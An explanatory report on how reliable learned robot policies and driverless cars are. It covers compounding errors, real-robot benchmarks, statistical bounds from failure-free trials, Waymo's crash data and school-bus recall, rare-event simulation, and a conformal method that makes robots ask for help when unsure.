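A skilled operator usually picks up a mug cleanly, so demonstrations rarely show what to do when it hangs crookedly from the gripper. A robot that grips the mug badly is therefore prone to the drift that Firoozi and colleagues described, in which one error makes the next more likely. In a long task, these errors have more time to accumulate.

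In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved a limit on how bad it can get. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong movement with probability ε in the situations that occur in the demonstrations, and the task takes T steps. A step here is a single decision by the policy, which may make several a second. If mistakes did not affect one another, the expected number would be εT. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the policy lost and every later step goes wrong too, so a first mistake at step t leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Adding this up over all steps gives at most

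εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

which is within Ross and Bagnell's bound of εT². With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a run would have 0.1 mistakes on average if they were independent and about 5 in the worst case. With 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and about 20, so doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

The bound explains how a policy can match recorded demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail at a long job. Engineers who test each step separately, from a tidy starting position, may therefore overestimate how well the steps will work in sequence. The bound does not predict how often a particular robot will fail, because many slips are harmless.

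### Four tasks on a low-cost arm

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, examined how such failures unfold on a cheap open-source tabletop arm. People operated the arm remotely to record 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The researchers then trained four policies on the recordings: three vision-language-action models and ACT, an older kind of policy that learns from the demonstrations alone. Each policy attempted each task 20 times. These are the success rates in per cent:

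| Policy | Move a pen from left to right | Put a pen in a holder | Pack all the snacks in a box | Put the pink block on a plate and remove the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95 | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Wall-X | 95 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| ACT | 75 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 70 | 45 | 10 | 5 |

Every policy did far worse when it had to handle several objects. With only 20 trials per task, the individual figures are imprecise, and π0.5's true success rate for packing could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 74 per cent. But all four policies scored at least 40 percentage points lower on packing a box than on moving one pen.

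Yu and Qiu sorted the failures into four types:

- Unstable grasp: the gripper fails to take hold of an object or lets it slip.
- Repetition loop: the arm repeats the same movements without getting any further.
- State mismatch: the policy acts as if an earlier step had worked, for example by carrying an empty gripper to the box.
- Precision misalignment: the movement is right but not accurate enough, so the pen misses the holder.

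They write that they gave each failed trial one main type, but their counts show that most failures involved several. Of the 181 failed trials, 171 included an unstable grasp, 171 a repetition loop, 130 a state mismatch and 17 a misalignment. The totals don't show which problem came first, but a plausible sequence is that the gripper misses an object and the arm then either keeps trying the same grasp or carries on without the object. State mismatches differed most between the policies, occurring in 52 of ACT's 53 failures but only 16 of π0.5's 35.

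The policies also differed in how often they recovered. π0.5 recovered in 8 of the 26 cases where the researchers saw an opportunity, Wall-X in 8 of 39, ACT in 2 of 31 and SmolVLA in 1 of 31. Recovery seems to account for much of the difference in packing. Yu and Qiu count 6 of π0.5's 11 successful packing runs as recoveries, and 5 of Wall-X's 6. ACT and SmolVLA never recovered on this task, and each packed the box only twice. The recovery rates are approximate because it is unclear what the researchers counted as an opportunity. For example, ACT failed all 20 attempts at sorting the blocks, but they recorded only seven opportunities to recover.

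The arm's imprecise motors may have caused some of these failures. People completed all four tasks with the same arm when they recorded the demonstrations, so the hardware can do them, but Yu and Qiu do not report how often the operators failed. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 tasks on real robots, allows a fairer comparison. Human operators with more than 1,500 hours of experience each perform the same tasks by remote control, under the same constraints as the policies.

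### Who sets up the test

Developers who test their own policies can easily favour them, even unintentionally. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) tries to prevent this with blind comparisons at seven universities. An evaluator sets up a scene of their choice, invents a task and runs two policies in turn without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress and says which did better. The researchers collected 612 comparisons of seven policies on one type of robot arm. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to the ranking from all these runs than was the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks.

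Unlike many policies in the simulated LIBERO tests, these policies coped well with different camera angles, lighting and backgrounds, probably because their training data came from many real places. They were fairly good at simple jobs such as picking up, pushing or toppling an object, and much worse at folding cloth, using tools and following instructions with several steps. According to an AI-written summary of the evaluators' comments, the strongest policy, a version of π0, sometimes moved the arm back and forth, froze or picked up the wrong object when a task required precise alignment or several steps.

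Blind testing works only if evaluators finish the comparisons they start. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left their assigned RoboArena evaluations incomplete. A team that recognised its own policy could improve its ranking by abandoning the comparisons it was losing. RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies that have few results.

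The person who arranges the objects can also affect the outcome. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by having three kinds of tester run the same policies on two tasks. A policy's own developers got the best results. They placed the objects seemingly at random but favoured positions where earlier runs had succeeded. Testers new to the task got less stable results because they did not know how much to vary the positions. RoboChallenge therefore overlays a photograph from an unused demonstration on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This makes the test repeatable but keeps it close to the training data.

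RoboChallenge lets developers control ten robots over the internet. Its first benchmark has 30 table-top tasks, and these were the results at its launch in October 2025:

| Policy | Success rate (%) | Progress score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained by the organisers | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| π0, trained by the organisers | 28.3 | 46.4 |
| π0.5, generalist version | 17.7 | 31.3 |
| CogACT | 11.7 | 21.8 |
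| π0, generalist version | 9.0 | 20.2 |

The progress score gives credit for completed stages. When opening a drawer, for example, the robot earns 2 points for reaching it, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for returning to its starting position. The generalist versions of π0.5 and π0, which are meant to handle many tasks with one model, did much worse than the versions the organisers trained. But student volunteers trained the generalist versions, so differences in training skill may explain part of the gap. Yakefu and colleagues also admit that, because the policies run on the developers' own computers, they cannot check which model is controlling the robot, or whether a person is.

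### Tests at 124 sites

For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired operators instead of relying on volunteers. In September and October 2026, they tested eight systems on four kinds of robot: the SO-101, a Franka research arm, a two-armed robot called YAM, and the Unitree G1 humanoid.

In the first part, operators made blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They invented 5,699 tasks, and the systems had no training on any of them. Robots succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on tasks that the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but 0.4 per cent of the time on those rated 9 or 10. No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any of the six task categories, which included opening and closing things and handling cloth.

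Three of the eight systems (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) were general AI models that controlled the robots through a software interface. In 901 comparisons with vision-language-action models, the general models got further in 394, less far in 265 and equally far in 242. Specialised training on robot data therefore gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar tasks. MolmoAct2 was the best of the specialised models in all six categories, but some of the researchers had helped to build it. Blind scoring limits bias in the judgments, but it does not remove any advantage MolmoAct2 had because two of the robots were used in setups that matched its training data.

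The second part was much easier. The researchers trained the five specialised models on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test. Each robot had five tasks, with 25 trials per model and task. These are the average success rates in per cent:

| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 78 | 82 | 59 | 40 | 37 |
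| Franka | 84 | 42 | 54 | 16 | 41 |
| YAM | 94 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| G1 humanoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded in all 25 trials at sweeping with a dustpan, at a task with a microwave door and at clearing a table. A learned policy can therefore be quite dependable at a fixed job it has practised in the same room. GR00T and LingBot scored low on that robot partly because operators stopped some tests for safety. They ended GR00T's microwave test after nine trials and LingBot's drawer test after one, and the researchers counted the remaining trials as failures.

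The humanoid's tasks included putting a plate in a rack, folding a towel and loading a washing machine. No model completed any of them in 625 trials, and on average the models met 13 to 23 per cent of the criteria for progress. The humanoid sometimes had to walk as well as use its hands, so this result does not isolate the effect of having more steps in a task.

Some failures happened at the end of the task. When closing a laptop with the Franka arm, π0.5 got the lid nearly shut in all 25 trials but closed it fully in 17. MolmoAct2 got it nearly shut in 24 and closed it fully in 7. Even a nearly shut lid would be a problem in a longer task, because a robot that then unplugged the laptop and put it in a bag would be carrying it partly open.

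Performance without task training was a poor guide to performance with it. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five specialised models without task training and first with it. A buyer needs to know whether the models in a published ranking were trained on the tasks.

### Whole household activities in simulation

Closing a laptop is still a short job. The BEHAVIOR challenge sets much longer household activities, but it runs them in simulation, so its robots do not have to deal with worn motors or real crumbs. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by the average share of a task's goals that they achieve. These are the top four entries in the provisional results for 2025, measured on tests that the organisers had kept back:

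| Team | Whole task completed (%) | Average share of goals achieved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 7.6 | 12.0 |

Five of the 18 entries never completed a task, even on the public version of the test. The winner completed 12.4 per cent of its runs, which contributed 12.4 of its 26.0 points. The other 87.6 per cent contributed 13.6 points, so a failed run met about 16 per cent of its goals on average. Most failed runs therefore left much of the work undone, unlike the arm with the laptop, which fell just short.

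### What developers report

Robot companies publish more encouraging results. In *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), two authors at the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed these claims task by task. They did not run the robots themselves, so the figures below still come from the companies or from people in the industry:

| Developer | Task | Reported success | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
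| Physical Intelligence | A set of hard tasks, including unlocking a door with a key | About 52% | Company's results |
| ByteDance | Threading shoelaces | 83% | Company's results |
| Figure | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% | One uncut hour of video |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | Company's claim about its factory |
| Several | Picking and moving warehouse goods | Over 99% | Interviews with roboticists |

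Many other demonstrations come without a success rate. For example, Skild AI showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case, but not how many attempts it needed or whether it could handle another brand. A video proves that a robot can do something at least once. Figure's hour-long recording is better evidence because viewers can count the failures, although it covers only one setting and the company chose to publish it.

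The high success rates in warehouses and factories would also be less useful in a kitchen. If a sorting robot mishandles one package in 20, the other 19 still reach the right belt, and a worker can deal with the one it missed. But if a robot fails at one step in 20 during long household jobs where each step depends on the last, it will fail at most of those jobs. Rivière and Denain found that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta.

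In outside tests, the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 depended heavily on the setting. The model succeeded in 56 per cent of Yu and Qiu's trials and 43 per cent of RoboChallenge's. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 78 to 94 per cent of trials on three arm robots but in none on a humanoid. People outside the company did the final training in each case, so a low score may partly reflect their methods. A buyer adapting the model to a new job would face the same difficulty.

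### Training on the robot's own mistakes

If robots fail because their demonstrations contain no mistakes, one solution is to record what to do after a mistake. In 2011, Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a method called DAgger that does this:

1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches, including bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation.
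4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square, if the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game. A policy trained only on the expert's driving kept falling off the track, however much data they added. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

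Labeling thousands of separate movements by hand is awkward on a physical robot. Engineers more often let the robot work until something goes wrong, then take over by remote control and record the correction. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained its policy π*0.6 on such corrections and on the robot's own successful and failed attempts. The company said this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number completed per hour. These results come from the company's own trials, but a gain of this size is plausible given how rarely the policies in Yu and Qiu's study recovered.

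The arithmetic of long tasks also explains why recovery is so valuable. If a robot succeeds at a step with probability p and recovers from a failure with probability r, the step ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r. For 20 steps with p at 95 per cent, the chance of finishing the job is:

| Failures from which the robot recovers | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 31% (π0.5's rate on the SO-101) | 49% |
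| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |

A robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and recovers from nine in ten failures does as well as one that never recovers but gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time. For a robot that often drops things, learning to pick them up again may be easier than learning not to drop them. The calculation assumes that each recovery leaves the task as if nothing had gone wrong. That is reasonable for a dropped towel, but better recovery won't help if the robot drops a glass and it breaks.

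## Driverless cars and how much testing it takes to bound a failure rate

A robot that completes a job 20 times in a row may still fail at it one time in ten. Each further success makes a high failure rate less plausible, and a short calculation gives the number of trials needed to support a given claim. A maker needs about 300 trials without a failure to promise that a robot arm succeeds 99 per cent of the time. For fatal car crashes, the testing required is hundreds of millions of miles, a distance that Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, has only recently approached.

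### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5 per cent or less, a perfect run would be a surprising result for such an unreliable robot, so engineers reject that failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. The condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

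Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Success rate to establish | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 |

The same formula can be used in reverse to find the lowest success rate consistent with a run of trials without failure. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is above 86 per cent (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861), and 100 in 100 that it is above 97 per cent. Many papers instead print a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. For 100 successes in 100 trials, its lower end is 96.4 per cent. π0.5, which swept with a dustpan successfully in all 25 trials, could still fail at that task as often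 as about one time in nine.

Establishing a success rate above 99 per cent takes 299 trials if the robot never fails, and 473 if it fails once. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good can make the robot seem more reliable than it is.

### How many trials robot researchers run

The tests of physical robots in the previous section mostly used 20 or 25 trials per task, which is enough to identify a bad policy but often too few to choose between two decent ones. If two policies both have a true success rate of 70 per cent and each gets 20 trials, there is more than a one-in-five chance that their scores will differ by at least four successes, so a result of 16 against 12 is weak evidence that one is better. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about 80 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of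 detecting a difference between true success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, and about 1,100 trials of each if the rates are 80 and 75 per cent.

Some robotics researchers have pressed for stricter evaluation. In 2024, Joseph Vincent and colleagues published a method for calculating a lower bound on a policy's performance, at a chosen confidence level, from a limited number of trials. In a 2025 study of policies trained on many tasks, the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials per policy and task, and warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Even 50 trials leave considerable uncertainty. If 40 succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 66 to 90 per cent.

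### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They treated each mile as a trial. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 and 3/p is about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure in its account of the study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

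If one death occurred during testing, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two deaths about 578 million. These distances would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles before its record could be expected to show any improvement at 95 per cent confidence.

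Injuries are far more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that their injury rate is no higher. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

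### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers all crashes regardless of fault. The last two columns below are approximate counts calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided.

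| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Injury crashes were 82 per cent less frequent than in the human baseline, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent. The reduction varied by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the baseline, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

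Waymo built the baseline from police-reported crashes and traffic estimates in the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes, which a federal estimate puts at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, its cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than the baseline.

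The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the accounts of the robotaxis' crashes and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. That left 64 crashes, compared with about 203 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Deciding which crashes would have been reported is subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the two methods of handling unreported crashes make different assumptions and both find a large reduction.

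*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, so it cannot measure the overall crash rate. It also finds evidence of an advantage at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

### Deaths, new cities and the average driver

Small crash counts limit what these comparisons can show. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, a 2020 Waymo paper, explains that minor crashes happen much more often than severe ones, so fewer miles are enough to compare their rates. Across all its cities combined, Waymo has enough miles for a clear result on crashes involving any injury, airbag deployment and now serious injury. Single cities may not have enough. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have none about 15 per cent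 of the time.

It is still unsettled whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The IIHS researchers found no fatal Waymo crashes in their 50 million miles. On comparable roads, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 1.1 for every 50 million. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

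The same study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on two crashes, so the true rate could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

Both human baselines include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still do worse than a careful driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an ordinary fleet, including old cars, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly answers this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), over 25.3 million miles Waymo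 had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the robotaxi had no occupants who could be injured. This reduction in injuries benefits the public if robotaxis replace other cars, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

### The school-bus fault

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says aggregate safety figures can be publicity that plays down unusual cases. The behaviour of Waymo's cars around school buses is the best-documented example of a problem that an average can hide.

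Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop and then drive on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo traced the fault to two parts of its software. An existing feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a release dated 20 August added a new method of predicting what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a stopped Waymo as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

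The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the district said that five of them happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by the end of January 2026.

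One later violation resulted from a human error that no correction to the prediction software could have prevented. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

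In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the known violations had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it has improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so citations can miss violations. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in 10,000 encounters ends in a violation would take about 30,000 monitored encounters without one. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week, so it could collect that evidence within months.

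### How a safer fleet can repeat one error

Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Even if they are not, its overall crash record could be just as good, because a crash rate averages over every mile, few miles involve a stopped school bus, and most violations hurt nobody. If each of the 32 violations in Austin and Atlanta had carried a 1 per cent chance of hitting a child, the expected number of injuries would be about 0.3, far too small to notice beside the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided.

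The error is still unacceptable to a school district, which cares about the risk at its own bus stops. The cars also share software, so they repeat the same error in a way that human drivers don't. Waymo's August release put the fault into about 3,000 cars, whereas a driver who misunderstands the law on school buses affects only one. The company can correct the whole fleet just as quickly, but only after someone has noticed and understood the fault.

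Shared software can also cause many failures at once. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so a thousand identical cars in the same power cut don't count as a thousand separate trials.

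Another federal investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, leaving her with minor injuries. She had run out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo stated that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was driving cautiously enough before she ran out, given the school and the children nearby, which its fast reaction does not settle.

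### Changes of software, city and weather

The bound assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. In a robotaxi fleet, both soon change.

Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. A release a month later made cars drive past school buses. The earlier miles could not have revealed this fault, because the older software did not have it. Restarting the count after each release would be the strict solution, but it is hardly practical. Even at the pace of spring 2026, when Waymo added about 50 million miles in three months, its cars would need over 16 months to cover 275 million miles, with no change to the software.

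Engineers therefore reuse some of the old evidence, reasoning that most of the software is unchanged and has passed its tests again. This is often reasonable, but it relies on their judgement about what the change can affect. In the school-bus case, a new prediction method changed the effect of a feature that nobody had altered.

A new city has different roads, drivers and customs, and the IIHS researchers warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Waymo (2025) made no comparison with human drivers in Atlanta or in Mountain View, California, because its cars had driven too few miles there. The comparisons also exclude freeways, so they offered little assurance when Waymo began driving on freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout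 the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that followed, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

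Weather can expose a long-standing fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years. Waymo had no finished software remedy when it filed the recall. In the meantime, it kept cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. With this restriction, the cars operate in a narrower range of conditions, so Waymo has less to prove about them.

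### Testing rare events more often

Engineers can create rare dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles. A company that wants 3,000 encounters, enough to exclude a violation rate of one in 1,000, would need 6 million miles of ordinary driving. On a test track or in a simulator, it needs only 3,000 runs. To estimate the risk per mile, engineers multiply the failure rate in these runs by how often the situation occurs on the road. GlobalSpec lists such scenario tests among RAND's suggested alternatives, along with simulators, accelerated testing, mathematical models and pilot studies.

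Simulation can go further with a method called importance sampling. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality, and engineers then give each failure less weight to compensate. If f(x) is the real probability of a simulated trip x, and g(x) is the probability with which the simulator generates it, the estimated failure rate over N trips is

p ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

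where the sum includes only the trips that end in failure. For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car on one real trip in 100,000, and the simulator includes this in half of its trips. Each failure in such a trip then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 10,000 simulated trips produce 50 of these failures, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or one failure in 10 million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce even one.

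A related method, called splitting, divides a rare accident into more common stages. Engineers first estimate how often the car comes within ten metres of a pedestrian, then how often that gap shrinks to less than two metres, and then how often that ends in contact. If each stage has a probability of one in 100, a crash has a probability of one in a million, but a few thousand runs at each stage can give a useful estimate.

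Simulation can also make a small number of real robot trials more informative. The tester repeats each real trial in a simulator, uses the pairs to measure the simulator's error, and corrects the results of a much larger set of simulated trials accordingly. If the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is ρ, the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls to about 1 − ρ² times the original number. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it, while 0.3 saves only 9 per cent. The same correction could in principle make generated video more useful as a simulator, despite its errors in physics.

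All of these methods replace some of the driving with assumptions. Importance sampling needs a good estimate of how often pedestrians step out, and if that estimate is ten times too low, that part of the risk will be underestimated by the same factor. A simulator also has to reproduce the causes of failure. One that models the bus and the car perfectly but leaves out the remote assistant would not have produced the violation of 12 January.

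## Safeguards around an unverified model

Besides counting failures over many trials or miles, engineers can add safeguards that work while the robot runs, even if they cannot verify its central model. One kind makes the robot ask a person when it is unsure, and another overrides movements that would cause a collision. Both come with mathematical guarantees that hold under certain conditions on how and where the robot works, without requiring any proof about the model itself.

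### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that lets a language model plan a robot's next step but makes the robot ask when the choice is unclear. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, and a wrong guess could start a fire.

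The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and software adds option E for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability the model gives each letter. Comparing letters is fairer than comparing sentences, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities just for having more tokens.

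Language models are often confident and wrong, so these probabilities are not reliable by themselves. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's raw confidence into a set of options with a known minimum chance of including the right one. For a failure rate of at most ε, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect n example situations of the kind the robot will meet, and a person marks the right option in each.
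2. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Software sorts the scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new situation, software scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

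With 99 examples and ε = 0.1, (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives at least 20 per cent confidence. If the model gives 55 per cent to the plastic bowl and 35 per cent to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives 90 per cent to the plastic bowl, only that option remains and the robot acts without asking.

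The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its right option is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right option.

This argument holds even for a poor model. Its high scores on the examples raise the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. The argument does require enough examples. With only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the minimum is 99 examples.

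The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected. With 99 examples, the true rate for a particular set would usually lie between about 85 and 94 per cent. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter cut-off so that they can be 99 per cent sure their own set gives at least the promised rate. To promise 85 per cent in this way, they need to aim for about 89 per cent.

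Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each step affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo gives each plan the score of its worst step and calibrates on entire plans. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, which is more useful than a separate 90 per cent guarantee for each step.

### Success rates and the number of questions

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, of which the model knew only some. The other worked in an office kitchen with instructions such as the one about the bowl. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which keeps adding options until their combined confidence reaches a chosen total, and with a robot that never asks. These are the results in per cent:

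| Task and method | Promised success | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Food, simpler rule | – | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Food, no questions | – | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, no questions | – | 62 | 51 | 0 |

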